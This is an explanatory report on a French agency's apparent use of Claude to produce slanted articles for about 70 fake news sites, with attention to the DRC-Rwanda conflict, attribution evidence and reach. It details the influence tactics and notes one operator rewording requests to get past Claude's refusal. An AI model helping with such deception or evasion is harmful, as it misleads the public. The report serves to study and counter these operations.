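# The DR Congo fake news case: AI company disclosures and information integrity in the Global South

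## What is an influence operation, and what is at stake in DR Congo?

The DR Congo fake news case involves about 70 websites that posed as independent news outlets. In September 2026 the US company Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reported that a French advertising agency had used Claude to fill these sites with articles. The conflict between the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and neighbouring Rwanda was a prominent topic on the sites. Most of what outsiders know about the network comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in protecting its own reputation. The case is hard to judge without some knowledge of the conflict and of how Congolese people get their news.

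### The terms

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion by deception, usually about who runs or pays for the effort. This definition excludes much ordinary persuasion, such as an embassy lobbying through a one-sided press release under its own letterhead, which openly identifies the source.

Here is an invented example. A mining company wants a licence in a province where most villagers oppose the mine. It pays a public relations firm abroad, which builds twelve news sites with names like *Lakeside Courier*, each with its own logo and made-up reporters. Most days the sites publish football and weather reports. About once a week, all twelve publish an article claiming that local people are eager for the mine. The firm also controls a few hundred accounts on X, which it uses to share the articles as if ordinary readers had come across them.

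The scheme is an influence operation. A single firm runs all the sites and accounts but presents them as unrelated, which specialists call coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a phrase that Facebook popularised from 2018. Because a client pays the firm for this work, it is also influence-as-a-service. The articles could be accurate, and some villagers may really want the mine. Readers would still be deceived, because they would think the articles came from twelve independent newsrooms when one client was behind them all.

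The United Nations' *Global Principles for Information Integrity* (2024) lists "mainstream public relations firms" among those whom states, politicians and companies hire for manipulation campaigns, sometimes across borders. YAC News' *Russian networks and Israeli contractors spread disinformation across Africa* (2026) describes the same trade in Africa and notes that it is sometimes possible to identify the people who do the work but harder to establish who commissioned it.

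Such schemes damage information integrity. The United Nations says this entails "a pluralistic information space that champions human rights" and also promotes peace and a sustainable future. That definition is broad enough to cover almost anything good. Bot Populi's *UN Global Principles on Information Integrity*, a critical essay, calls the term highly contested and notes that an earlier UN policy brief defined it more narrowly. The UN text also says, more concretely, that accurate and reliable information should be available to everyone from a range of sources. For practical purposes, information integrity means that people can find such information and can tell where it comes from. The twelve invented news sites would make it harder to tell where information comes from, even when every article was true.

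### The conflict between the DRC and Rwanda

Eastern Congo has been at war, with pauses, for about thirty years. In 1994 extremists in Rwanda murdered hundreds of thousands of people, most of them Tutsi, and many of the killers then fled across the border into Congo. The FDLR, a militia with roots in that exodus, still operates there, and Rwanda cites it as a threat. About 100 armed groups now compete for a foothold in the mineral-rich region, according to the Associated Press (AP) in ABC News' *Rebels advance toward key city in eastern Congo, sending residents fleeing* (2026). The conflict has driven millions of people from their homes.

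The March 23 Movement (M23) is at the centre of the current fighting. The DRC, the United States and UN experts accuse Rwanda of backing it. In January 2025, M23 overran Goma, the capital of North Kivu province. In February it took Bukavu, the capital of neighbouring South Kivu, and the provincial authorities moved south to the city of Uvira (Xinhua, *Civilians flee as rebels advance toward eastern DR Congo's strategic city*, 2026).

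Diplomats have since worked on two tracks. On the first, the DRC and Rwanda signed a peace accord in Washington on 4 December 2025. The United States also made economic agreements with each country, partly to gain access to critical minerals. The accord did not stop M23, which was already marching on Uvira and took the city on 10 December. Accounts differ on when it withdrew. Deutsche Welle, in an interview published by allAfrica as *Accord de Washington* (2026), said the rebels left within days, while the AP and Xinhua reported that they withdrew in January.

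In the second track, Qatar mediates between the Congolese government and M23 itself. Their representatives met in Switzerland from 17 to 21 August 2026, with the United States, Togo and the African Union also involved, according to allAfrica's *Joint Statement Between DR Congo and the Alliance Fleuve Congo/March 23 Movement* (2026). They agreed on a roadmap for further talks. The fighting continued, as Radio France Internationale (RFI) noted in allAfrica's *DR Congo and M23 Rebels Agree On Roadmap for Peace* (2026).

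In October 2026 Joseph Kabila, president of the DRC until 2019, took charge of a rebel coalition called the Front for the Refoundation of the Nation (FRN), which includes M23. A Congolese military court had sentenced him to death in absentia the year before for treason and war crimes; he calls the trial political. By mid-November his coalition had launched an offensive in South Kivu, but the extent of its territory had barely changed, according to Africa Confidential's *Kabila's coalition tests its limits* (2026). At the end of the month its fighters took Luvungi, about 65 kilometres north of Uvira, and advanced towards the city. More than 30,000 people sought asylum in Burundi within three days, according to *Crise autour d'Uvira* (2026), on the Congolese news site mediacongo.net. In the Deutsche Welle interview, which marked a year since the Washington accord, the Congolese foreign minister,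 Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, conceded that the accord had achieved little on the ground.

### Who gains from shaping opinion

The two sides disagree about what kind of war this is. *Un an après les Accords de Washington* (2026), on mediacongo.net, reports that the Congolese government condemned the December fighting as a new Rwandan offensive. Kabila, quoted in Xinhua's *DR Congo's former president Kabila backs peace process* (2026), presented himself in Goma on 1 December as a Congolese leader who wants "a genuine peace that honors all Congolese" and whose forces protect civilians and pursue those who break the ceasefire.

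Which version foreign governments believe affects whom they put pressure on. If they see a Rwandan invasion, Rwanda faces penalties, as it did in 2026. On 28 October the United States imposed sanctions on the Rwandan defence ministry, as the AP reported in ABC News' *US imposes sanctions on Rwandan defense ministry* (2026). The US Treasury also sanctioned Zigama, a Rwandan financial institution that it found had handled payments for the Rwandan army and M23, according to Human Rights Watch's *New US Sanctions Target Rwanda’s Abusive Role in Eastern Congo* (2026). If foreign governments see a home-grown rebellion instead, the pressure shifts to the Congolese government to make concessions. Well before the October sanctions, Rwanda's foreign minister, Olivier Nduhungirehe, told RFI that Rwanda was getting unfair blame while the Congolese government failed to keep its own commitments, as reported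 in allAfrica's *U.S. Shows 'Increasingly Blatant' Bias Over DR Congo Peace Deal* (2026).

The argument is also about mining money. That interview followed an earlier round of US sanctions over alleged trafficking of minerals out of areas that M23 controls. Traders may lose customers if their ore has a reputation for funding rebels. Companies that hope for licences also have reason to care whether investors see the region as a war zone or an opportunity.

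Armed groups need to persuade local people. When the FRN's fighters entered Luvungi, they went to the town centre, held a meeting and told people not to be afraid, a local youth leader told the AP. They promised that this time they would stay. A force that wants to govern a town needs residents to remain, trade and obey, and they are more likely to do so if they think the new rulers are legitimate.

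Many parties have a motive to plant stories about this war, so motive alone cannot identify the client behind any particular set of fake sites.

### How news reaches people

Radio matters a great deal in the DRC because people can listen without a data plan or the ability to read. The best-known station intended for a national audience is Radio Okapi, which the UN peacekeeping mission and the Swiss media charity Fondation Hirondelle set up in 2002. It broadcasts on FM in eleven cities, including Goma and Bukavu, with news bulletins in French, the official language, and in the four national languages, Kikongo, Lingala, Swahili and Tshiluba.

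Online, people get news from sites such as mediacongo.net, from small provincial outlets, and from whatever friends, pastors and politicians post on WhatsApp, Facebook, TikTok and X. News moves between these channels. On 30 November 2026, as the rebels approached, a rumour spread that the governor of South Kivu had fled Uvira for Burundi. Radio Okapi's *Depuis Uvira, le gouverneur Purusi dément avoir fui* (2026) reports that he posted a video on social media that evening, saying he was at home in Uvira and the city was calm, and telling traders and public services to reopen the next morning. The radio station then put his denial on its website. The next day RFI still described Uvira as tense, in allAfrica's *«Les rebelles n'ont pas reculé»* (2026). Families in the city had to decide whether to pack based on a rumour, a politician's video and some distant gunfire.

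A third of the world's people were still offline in 2024, according to the United Nations, and most people in the DRC probably still are. Fondation Hirondelle's *Why journalistic rigor matters more than ever* (2025) argues that fact-checked news fails to reach the least connected people and speakers of languages neglected online, and that rumour quickly fills the gap where no journalists work.

The fake news network published on websites and on X, so it could directly reach only people who were online and could read the language of the articles. That suggests an audience of city residents, journalists, officials and Congolese abroad, and probably excludes most villagers in the Kivus. An article could still reach others if a radio presenter picked it up or somebody read it aloud from a phone.

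### The killings in Tshopo

In October 2025, events in Tshopo, a forested province in the north-east, showed how far a false story can spread and what it can lead to. A rumour went through the villages that a mysterious illness was making men's genitals shrink, according to Reuters' investigation *Fake rumors, real killings* (May 2026). Local officials looked into the claims of five alleged victims and found no evidence of any disease.

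Churches helped spread the story. In one video, a taxi driver said on stage at a Christian gathering that a megachurch pastor in Kisangani, the provincial capital, had cured him by prayer. A church worker posted the video on TikTok. It has also had more than 300,000 views on the Facebook page of Boyoma Revolution, a news site that lists an address in Marseille. A second church posted its own claim of a miracle cure on 3 October.

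Three days later, a team of health workers arrived in the Isangi area to carry out a vaccine research survey unrelated to the rumour. In the village of Ilambi, young men saw outsiders in high-visibility vests with tablet computers and accused them of spreading the disease. Two doctors, Placide Mbungi and John Tangakeya, tried to explain, but the mob killed them on the spot. In nearby Yafira, a crowd killed two of their colleagues, Mathieu Mosisi and Kevin Ilunga, who had gone to a policeman for help.

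The governor's office declared the rumour false the next day. Over the following month the Africa Infodemic Response Alliance, a network under the World Health Organization that monitors false health information, helped spread corrections on the radio in local languages, online and through community workers, but the rumour kept coming back. The alliance counts at least 17 reported killings linked to the rumour, including the four health workers. Reuters confirmed those four deaths with officials and a survivor but could not verify the others.

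It is difficult to say how much social media was to blame. The alliance's director, Elodie Ho, says that the rumour began in communities and that social and local media then amplified it. The 300,000 views are a running total, so they do not show how many people had watched the video by 6 October, or whether anyone in Ilambi had. There is also no sign that anyone planned or paid for the panic, which distinguishes it from an influence operation. Still, four people died because a crowd believed a false story, and anyone who deliberately plants such stories during the war can exploit the same readiness to believe them.

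### The count across Africa

Deliberate campaigns are common too. Most articles quote a count of 189 campaigns from the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Mapping a Surge of Disinformation in Africa* (13 March 2024), nearly four times the centre's count from 2022. West Africa had 72 of the campaigns, East Africa 33, Southern Africa 25, Central Africa 21 and North Africa 15, and another 23 crossed regions.

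The campaigns targeted at least 39 countries. According to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, 20 of these had been targeted at least three times, up from seven in 2022, and countries in conflict faced a median of five campaigns each. Foreign sponsors were behind about 60 per cent of the campaigns, according to *Disinformation campaigns on the African continent*, a podcast page about the mapping. ADF's *Russia Flooding Africa With Disinformation* (2024) attributes 80 campaigns to Russia.

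The Africa Center is an academic institution inside the US Defense Department, and ADF is a magazine of the US military's Africa Command. Both belong to a government that competes with Russia for influence on the continent, so their numbers call for some caution. However, the underlying material comes from more than 30 African research, media and fact-checking organisations, which makes it more credible. The number of documented campaigns also depends on how many people are looking for them, so part of the fourfold rise may reflect an increase in people looking. The centre itself calls the figure "surely an undercount", which seems right because it leaves out undetected campaigns.

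## What did Anthropic find, and how did the network work?

Anthropic reported the findings in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. This threat report describes misuse of the company's service that it has found and stopped. It covers seven kinds of misuse, including hacking, fraud and surveillance, and includes nine influence operations. Anthropic labels the operation with the Congolese material GTG-54002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's internal term for people it has observed abusing AI.

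Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France, but could not confirm which customers commissioned the articles. Its investigators could see the operators' instructions to Claude and the text Claude returned, but nobody outside the company can check that evidence. Once an article was online, the investigators could see only what was public on the websites and X accounts. Other researchers can therefore test what Anthropic says about the sites, at least while the pages or archived copies survive.

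### Setting up seventy newsrooms

The operators began by registering the domains from France over about ten weeks in mid-2025. The sites looked like unrelated local newsrooms serving different countries.

All of the sites ran on the same hosting and through a single deployment, which is a running copy of a piece of web software. One copy can serve dozens of sites and show each visitor a different newspaper depending on the address they typed. This saves the operators work but leaves a shared technical identifier on every site. Anthropic's investigators used the shared deployment to connect roughly 70 sites to one operator account, and the company published the identifier with a sample of the domains so that others could look for it.

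The shared hosting is probably the best evidence that the sites belonged together. But an ordinary web design firm might also host many clients' sites on one system without having any say over what they publish, so shared hosting alone would only prove that the same people looked after the technology. The case for common editorial control rests on everything else the sites had in common, starting with how they got their articles.

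The operators used Claude to write some articles from scratch and to rewrite others by legitimate journalists, adding a political slant for a particular country. According to Anthropic, every prompt specified the same layout, so software could publish the text on a website without an editor. The operators also designed the articles to raise their sites' search rankings. That would give them a reason to publish plenty of material that no political client cared about, because a steady flow of articles makes a site look more established to search engines and visitors.

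The network did not need an especially powerful model. Anthropic says none of the influence operations in the report used its most capable models, Fable and the Mythos class.

Claude refused requests from some of the other operators. A Turkish company that built an election manipulation platform for Malaysia, for example, had to reword its requests after Claude identified one document as material for political defamation. Anthropic mentions no refusals in the case of GTG-54002, which is unsurprising if most of its requests were for rewrites. Honest editors routinely ask for a shorter version or a version for foreign readers, and a single request of that sort doesn't show that the result will appear under a false name on one of seventy connected sites.

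The operators then signed the articles with the names of invented journalists, so each site appeared to have its own staff.

Each site also had a matching account on X, where the operators posted its articles. Besides these 70 accounts, they ran more than 250 others that posed as ordinary users and commented on the articles or shared them. Many had AI-generated profile photos, and most were created in June and July 2025, the same period as the websites.

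That works out at only three or four commenters per site. The Malaysian platform had about a thousand fake accounts and only one fake news outlet. The people behind GTG-54002 evidently put more effort into websites, possibly because a post on X drops out of view within hours, while somebody searching for "Rwanda minerals" can still find an article months later. Anthropic does not discuss the choice, so this is a guess, but it fits the operators' attention to search rankings.

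### Three ways to bend a story

Anthropic found that the operators repeatedly used three tactics. They rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories across borders into unrelated regions without their original context.

Suppose engineers close a bridge in southern Brazil for two weeks to replace worn bolts. The local paper prints a short report that gives the dates and the detour and doesn't mention politics.

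The operators want a version for a fake Brazilian site whose readers dislike the state governor. It keeps the details about the bolts and the detour but blames the drivers' trouble on the governor's years of neglect, which turns a notice about roadworks into a political story. The operators also run a second Brazilian site, which looks like a rival to the first and is aimed at people who like the governor. For that site they order a version that praises the governor for finally repairing what others left to rust.

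A third site, which poses as a newsroom in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, then runs the story. A Chinese company happened to build the bridge, so the headline is now about a Chinese-built bridge closed over safety fears. The article suggests that Congo should think hard about which foreigners it allows to build railways for its minerals. It leaves out the bolts and the fact that the bridge will reopen in a fortnight. Hardly anyone in Kinshasa would notice the omissions, though many people in southern Brazil would.

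A fact-checker would have trouble with all three versions. The bridge did close, a Chinese company did build it, and worn bolts are a safety problem. What misleads readers is the selection of facts, and the belief that three separate newsrooms made that selection for their own reasons. Another operator in the same report, in Bangladesh, worked much more crudely. He had Claude make up at least 300 stories outright and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A fact-checker can disprove an event that never happened. It is harder to disprove a slant. (GTG-54002 also published articles that Claude wrote from scratch, and Anthropic does not say what share of the total these made up, or how many contained plain falsehoods.)

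Anthropic concludes that the operators wrote for both sides because they changed their politics according to who was paying. Writing for both sides may also have helped in another way, since sites that disagree look independent of each other and can together attract readers from both camps. The agency would then already have outlets with a suitable reputation when a paying client came along.

### How much of it was about Congo?

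The operators published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of about 127 per site. Anthropic counted 318 articles on the DRC, about 3.6 per cent of the total. That percentage is approximate because 8,913 is a minimum and Anthropic does not explain how it decided that an article was about the DRC.

The percentage also describes the articles' topics and gives little information about their readers. The network could run an article about Congo on a site for Americans, or one about a Brazilian bridge on a site for Congolese readers. The 318 articles were spread across the network's sites, so some may well have been meant for people outside Congo. These numbers don't show how much of the total output was meant for Congolese readers.

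The DRC accounted for less than a twentieth of the articles, but Anthropic speaks of a "heavy focus" on the country, mainly because of the network's activity on X. In the first few weeks, the vast majority of the fake personas following the network's accounts had ties to the DRC. The account for its Congolese news page was also the most shared and most popular of the network's accounts at that time. Some of the commenting accounts worked in clusters to promote articles about the DRC.

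Anthropic describes the early following as "audience growth", an odd term for fake followers whom somebody had to create and give Congolese identities. The sharing may also have come largely from fake accounts, but Anthropic does not say who did it. The X data is therefore poor evidence that Congolese people liked the page. It is better evidence of where the operators, or whoever controlled the personas, focused their effort at the start. An agency equally interested in all its target countries would have had little reason to begin with fake Congolese followers.

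An account that presented itself as a Congolese civilian "digital army" followed several of the network's accounts. This doesn't prove much, since anyone on X can follow anyone else, and real patriots might have liked the posts. Anthropic repeats that it found no evidence that any government directed the network.

Two things weaken the claim that the network focused heavily on the DRC. First, there are no figures for other countries, so it is unclear whether 318 articles on the DRC is a lot compared with the sites' coverage of, say, Brazilian politics. Second, Anthropic says it found the account through its "ongoing investigations into influence operations in the region". It does not say which region, but central Africa seems most likely, because the sentence follows the passage on the DRC. Investigators who start from Congo will study the Congolese material most closely, and may have less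 to say about what the same people were doing in Brazil or France.

Overall, the evidence supports a special interest in Congo during the first weeks. Whether it lasted is much less clear.

### What the Congolese articles argued

The articles on the DRC mostly supported the Congolese government. Anthropic says they typically took its side on regional mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda.

"Typically" allows for exceptions, and there is no count of how many of the 318 articles took the government's side. Still, the operators wrote for opposing political camps across the network as a whole, but mostly supported one side on Congo. This consistency would make sense if a client had ordered it, and Anthropic says it found signs of one or more customers with a stake in the conflict. That isn't enough to conclude that the Congolese government was a customer, because mining investors and private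 supporters could want the same coverage.

### The other targets

Anthropic names Congo, the United States, Brazil and France as particular targets of the network, which aimed at audiences on six continents. Anthropic argues that targeting such different countries shows the lack of a single political agenda. This isn't very convincing by itself, since a campaign against, say, a trade agreement could easily cover all four. The opposite slants on the same stories are better evidence.

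The 70 sites published 8,913 articles in total, but the African coverage can give the impression that every site was about Congo. Tolerance.ca's *Anthropic a révélé une opération d'IA*, a short notice for an article by the citizen media network Global Voices, mentions 70 fake sites that produced at least 318 articles on the eastern conflict, Rwanda and minerals. PressAfrik's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, a text by RFI, also connects the 318 articles with the 70 sites and the 250 accounts. These numbers are right, but neither passage includes the total. Without it, the average site would seem to have published only four or five articles, and the network's output would look 28 times smaller than it was.

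*Manipulação política antes das eleições?* (Batista, 2026) told Brazilians in late September, shortly before their elections, about a network that had targeted the public in Brazil, and listed the DRC among the other countries. It also noted that the figures and the attribution come from Anthropic's own investigation, and that the company had not shown any effect on Brazilian opinion or votes. In Mexico, *Anthropic revela el uso de Claude en espionaje y fabricación de armas* (Rojas, 2026) summarized the case as a French advertising agency producing at least 8,913 fake articles with AI. That goes slightly beyond what Anthropic claims. The company says the network published 8,913 articles, but does not say that Claude produced all of them, and many were versions of true stories.

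### The timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | The operators register the domains within ten weeks. |
| June and July 2025 | Most of the commenting accounts appear on X. |
| 11 September 2025 | Sites in the network publish almost identical articles on the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. |
| Between December 2025 and August 2026 (exact date unknown) | Anthropic bans the account and the organisation behind it. |
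| 10 September 2026 | Anthropic publishes its report. |

The articles of 11 September 2025, published twelve weeks before the DRC and Rwanda signed their accord in Washington, are the clearest example of how the network operated. The operators changed the tone of each article to suit readers in a different region while spreading the links through numerous X accounts. Near-identical articles published within three minutes are not damning in themselves, because real newspapers do the same when they print a news agency's story. But real newspapers normally credit the agency, and they don't sign the story with an invented reporter's name or share one deployment with all the other papers that print it.

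Anthropic writes, "We detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025", the day the sites published those articles. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic noticed the activity that day, but it could also mean that investigators found the articles months later and saw that date on them. The second reading seems more likely. Anthropic says that it loses sight of an operation once the content is live, and that it found this account during wider investigations, so it had no obvious reason to be watching the sites that day.

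The difference matters for judging how fast the company reacted. If it did notice on 11 September, it waited more than eleven weeks until the earliest possible date of the ban, and almost a year before telling the public. Investigators sometimes have good reasons to wait, such as finding the rest of a network before its owners know they are being watched. Anthropic doesn't give such a reason, perhaps because it didn't wait.

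The account of the case doesn't give a date for the ban, but the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says it stopped the operation early, before it could build an authentic audience. But the operation wasn't very new by then. Most of the commenting accounts were at least four months old if the ban came on December 1, and more than a year old if it came at the end of August.

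The uncertainty also affects any estimate of the pace. If the sites began publishing in early July 2025 and stopped when the operators lost access to Claude, they published roughly 20 to 60 articles a day in total, or less than one per site. A small newsroom could easily produce that much for one site, but running 70 sites in about 20 languages would normally take a large staff, and a language model reduced that need.

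The ban only cut the operators off from Claude. Anthropic also set up new detection methods based on how the network behaved, and it shared indicators, or technical traces of the operation, to help other companies recognise it and act. Anthropic did not control the websites or the X accounts, and it does not say whether X or the hosting company removed any of them.

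## How strong is the evidence about who paid and who was reached?

Anthropic's account links the websites to a shared deployment, the deployment to a Claude account, the account to LKM Company, and the company to a paying client. Outsiders can test the first link. Only Anthropic can see the evidence for the next two, and it says it could not confirm who the client was.

There is good evidence that one operator ran the sites. The identification of LKM is plausible but relies on Anthropic's word. It is reasonable to suspect that the client had a stake in the war, but this is only a suspicion. Anthropic also says it found no evidence that a government directed the work. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence that no government was involved.

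### One operator

A journalist in Kinshasa who doubts that the sites belong together can start from what Anthropic published: a sample of the domains from different regions, the X account paired with each, and the identifier of the shared deployment. If the sites send that identifier to any visitor, she can search for other sites that carry it. Public records show when each domain was registered, and X shows the month each account joined. If archived copies exist, she can also compare the articles of 11 September 2025.

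If all of this matched, she could conclude without relying on Anthropic's word that one operator ran the sites. This claim deserves the best grade of the four because the company has published enough for others to show that it is wrong, if it is. But nobody seems to have published such a check. Anthropic says the full list of domains and accounts is "available separately", but does not say to whom.

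The journalist could not show that Claude wrote any of the articles, because only Anthropic holds the prompts and answers. In a case about Russian state media in the same report, Anthropic points to a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matches Claude's text exactly. Anthropic describes no such match for GTG-54002.

### LKM Company

Anthropic says almost nothing about how it identified the agency beyond "We traced the operation to LKM Company." The operators registered the domains from France, which is consistent with that attribution but doesn't single out LKM, because France has many advertising agencies.

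A company that sells access to an AI model normally has a customer's email address, payment details, IP addresses and conversations. Anthropic presumably looked at these records, and together they could be very persuasive. It does not say which of them pointed to LKM or how confident it is, though it may have good reasons to keep the records private.

The report gives more detail about some other cases. The Iranian operators repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude, and their documents had official branding in the footers. Anthropic then checked the people involved against public sources. The research project All Eyes on Wagner supplied the original tip about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was behind it. The account of GTG-54002 mentions no outside partner.

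The name on an account can also mislead. The same report describes an activist hacker who worked with stolen access keys, and a group that set up fake resellers to harvest customers' Claude logins. An employee or freelancer could also use a firm's account without management's knowledge. There is no sign that any of this happened at LKM, and Anthropic evidently held the agency responsible, since it banned the organisation as well as the account. But outsiders cannot rule these possibilities out.

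An earlier attribution in the DRC was more open about its evidence. Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates corruption and abuses linked to natural resources, was the target of a smear campaign there. It connected at least ten fake Twitter accounts to CMCT TCG, a communications agency in Kinshasa. The accounts posed as ordinary Congolese citizens and used stock photographs. Some had appeared within minutes of each other, with email addresses linked to the agency. Global Witness was hardly neutral, since it was investigating its own attackers, but readers of its findings can see the evidence for the accusation and dispute it.

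As of early December 2026, LKM has made no known public reply, and Anthropic does not mention asking the agency for comment. There is also no known French inquiry into the agency, and no journalist or researcher appears to have independently confirmed the attribution. A reply or an inquiry may have gone unnoticed, and silence from LKM would not be an admission.

News coverage does not fill this gap, because the outlets that name the agency all rely on Anthropic's report. PressAfrik repeats the attribution to LKM and adds that the clients remain unidentified. A Reuters summary, *Factbox-How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (Baptista and Vicens, 2026), presents the report's cases "as alleged by Anthropic".

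In June 2026 Viginum, the French state agency that monitors foreign digital interference, reported on a separate operation that had used fake news sites against three candidates of the left-wing party La France insoumise in local elections, according to franceinfo's *Faux sites, accusations trompeuses contre des candidats* (2026). But a French agency that runs sites from France may fall outside Viginum's remit unless somebody can show that a foreign client was involved, and nobody has identified the client.

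### The client

Anthropic suspects there was a paying client because of "signals" in the activity, but it does not describe them. They could be as strong as a client's name that Anthropic found in a prompt but could not verify, or as weak as the articles' pro-government slant.

Elsewhere Anthropic is less careful and treats the payments as established, saying that the network changed its politics depending on "whoever was paying at the time". But it describes no invoice, contract or price. It infers the payments from the fact that the sites supported opposing camps, as firms that sell influence do.

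Another possible explanation is that an advertising agency ran the sites for profit, without any political client. An agency can raise the search rankings of a large group of websites, then sell advertising space or links on them to businesses such as casinos or shoe shops. Anthropic says that every prompt included an instruction to put three or four links to other pages on the same site in each article, and that the articles were meant to raise the sites' search rankings. Such a business would want both. Political stories would also suit it because they attract clicks, and publishing opposite slants brings in readers from both sides.

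This explanation works better for Brazil than for Congo. In Congo, a paying client more easily explains the early fake followers and the mostly one-sided articles. The agency could also have done both kinds of business, or used the Congolese material to show a prospective client its work.

So it is fair to say that somebody with an interest in the conflict may have paid. Any specific name would be a guess.

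### Why "no evidence of government direction" settles little

It is reasonable to look for a hidden government client behind a private agency. Anthropic notes in its list of trends that hired firms give plausible deniability to the people who commission influence operations. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, interviewed an insider from the influence industry who said he paid small online outlets a few hundred euros to publish whatever he wanted. Part of the work was to make even a bloodthirsty dictator look "not so bad after all".

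A government that hired such a firm would give its instructions by phone, by email or in person. Someone at the firm would then ask Claude to rewrite an article in a certain tone, perhaps without knowing who the client was. Anthropic would see the request to Claude but not the government's instructions to the firm.

Finding no evidence of government involvement means less if such involvement rarely leaves a trace in the prompts. In a hypothetical set of 100 operations like this one, a government secretly directs 50. If its involvement leaves a trace one time in five, investigators will find evidence in 10 cases and nothing in 90, but a government is still behind 40 of those 90. Finding nothing has lowered the probability of government involvement from 50 per cent to 44 per cent. If involvement left a trace nine times in ten, finding nothing would lower it to about 9 per cent. Nobody knows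 the real rate for an agency like LKM, but it is probably much lower than for the Iranian officials who told Claude where they worked.

Anthropic's wording on GTG-54002 is also narrow. It mentions only state direction, while for the Bangladeshi fake news operation it says it found no evidence of "any state direction or funding". This may just be a different choice of words, but a government can pay for friendly coverage and leave the details to the agency.

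The absence of evidence about the client should barely change anyone's mind in either direction. None of this is evidence that the Congolese government, or any other, was the client.

### The "digital army"

The only detail that seems to point towards a Congolese patron is that an X account calling itself a civilian "digital army" followed several of the network's accounts. The public record would look the same under many explanations. For example, the account could belong to a patriotic student who likes posts that criticise Rwanda, to the client, who wants to see what the money has bought, or to the operators, who use it as one more persona. It could also be run by software that follows any account that mentions Goma.

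The description "digital army" is no help either, since it is just something the account's owner typed into a profile.

Better evidence would be something a stranger could not easily produce, such as the account sharing the sites' articles seconds after publication, before an ordinary reader could have found them, or using an email address belonging to the agency. Anthropic reports no such evidence and rightly draws no conclusion from the account.

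### How far did the articles spread?

To rate the reach of each operation, Anthropic uses the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, proposed it because outsiders rarely know what an operation was trying to achieve and so cannot measure whether it succeeded. They can observe where its content travelled. The mining company with its twelve fake news sites, the invented example from earlier, could climb the scale like this:

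| Category | What it takes | The mining campaign |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A single circle of X users passes the articles around. |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The same circle also shares them on Facebook. |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Football fans and church groups share them on X, Facebook and TikTok. |
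| Four | Mainstream media amplify the content outside social media | A national radio station reads out an article. |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for governor quotes the article at a rally. |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | The ministry grants the licence, citing the local support it has read about. |

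The scale measures danger as well as spread, so a call for violence puts an operation in Category Six even if almost nobody reads it.

Anthropic put GTG-54002 in Category Two. The articles appeared on two platforms, the network's own websites and X, but Anthropic found no evidence that they had spread beyond the network's own activity. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because a radio station broadcast its content daily on FM.

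The border with Category Three, which covers several communities on several platforms, is less clear. Anthropic evidently doesn't count an audience that the operators only aimed at, so writing for audiences on six continents didn't put the network in that category. But Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation there because matching videos appeared on various channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, even though it found no evidence of a wider audience beyond those channels. Another analyst could reasonably move either case by one category.

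The rating also depends on what Anthropic could see. Anthropic says that most of the content it identified got "little observable engagement from real audiences". Investigators can observe likes, replies and reposts on X, although they have to separate the real ones from those of the 250 fake accounts. Normally, only whoever runs a site and its hosting knows how many people opened an article. If a reader in Bukavu copied an article into a family WhatsApp group, no investigator would know. This is a serious gap in the evidence because so much news in the country spreads through such groups.

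The evidence shows no sign of a large audience, which is weaker than showing that there was no audience. It still has some value, because a story that had spread widely in Congo would probably have left public traces, such as a politician's post or a fact-checker's correction, and Anthropic mentions none.

Some campaigns don't need a large audience. A lobbyist who wants to reassure one mining investor can show that investor three articles from three apparently independent newspapers. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the Breakout Scale works well for operations that seek to go viral and poorly for those that don't need wide exposure. It quotes Anthropic's April 2025 statement that new frameworks were needed for operations that work through relationships and community ties. Anthropic still relied on the Breakout Scale to rate the DR Congo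 operation seventeen months later.

### Was it stopped early?

Anthropic says it disrupted the operation "early, before it could build an authentic audience". A network can publish a lot without gaining such an audience, but "early" is a generous description when this one had already published at least 8,913 articles.

Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic explains that it can often stop an operation while people are still preparing it. That would be early in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic did not stop this operation at that stage.

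The claim's other suggestion, that an audience would have come if Anthropic had not stepped in, is doubtful. The company says that influence operations often fail to reach real people, and a network that nobody reads after several months may well stay unread. Low readership therefore can't show that the ban worked. A better test would be whether the sites kept publishing with a different AI model afterwards, but Anthropic does not say whether they did.

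### Articles that wait to be found

The operators designed the articles to rank in search results, where an article can get its first reader a year after publication. Low readership at the time of the ban therefore matters less than it would for articles written for that day's readers. The operators may not have succeeded, since search engines tend to rank new sites poorly when no reputable site links to them, and Anthropic gives no figures on where these sites ranked.

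Chatbots are another way for a site's claims to reach people. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes them as competing with search engines as people's preferred way to look for information, including news. Many chatbots search the web and write answers from the pages they find, so a person may absorb a claim without visiting the site it came from. Counts of visitors or likes would not include that person.

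This is most likely on topics that people ask about but reliable sources hardly cover, which researchers call data voids. A mineral deal in one district of South Kivu could easily be a data void for someone searching in Portuguese, but the war in eastern Congo as a whole isn't one, at least in English and French.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit organisation that rates news sites for disinformation risk, commissioned a test of this problem. The researchers took claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover, and turned them into questions for two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), published in October, gives results for 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims:

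| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
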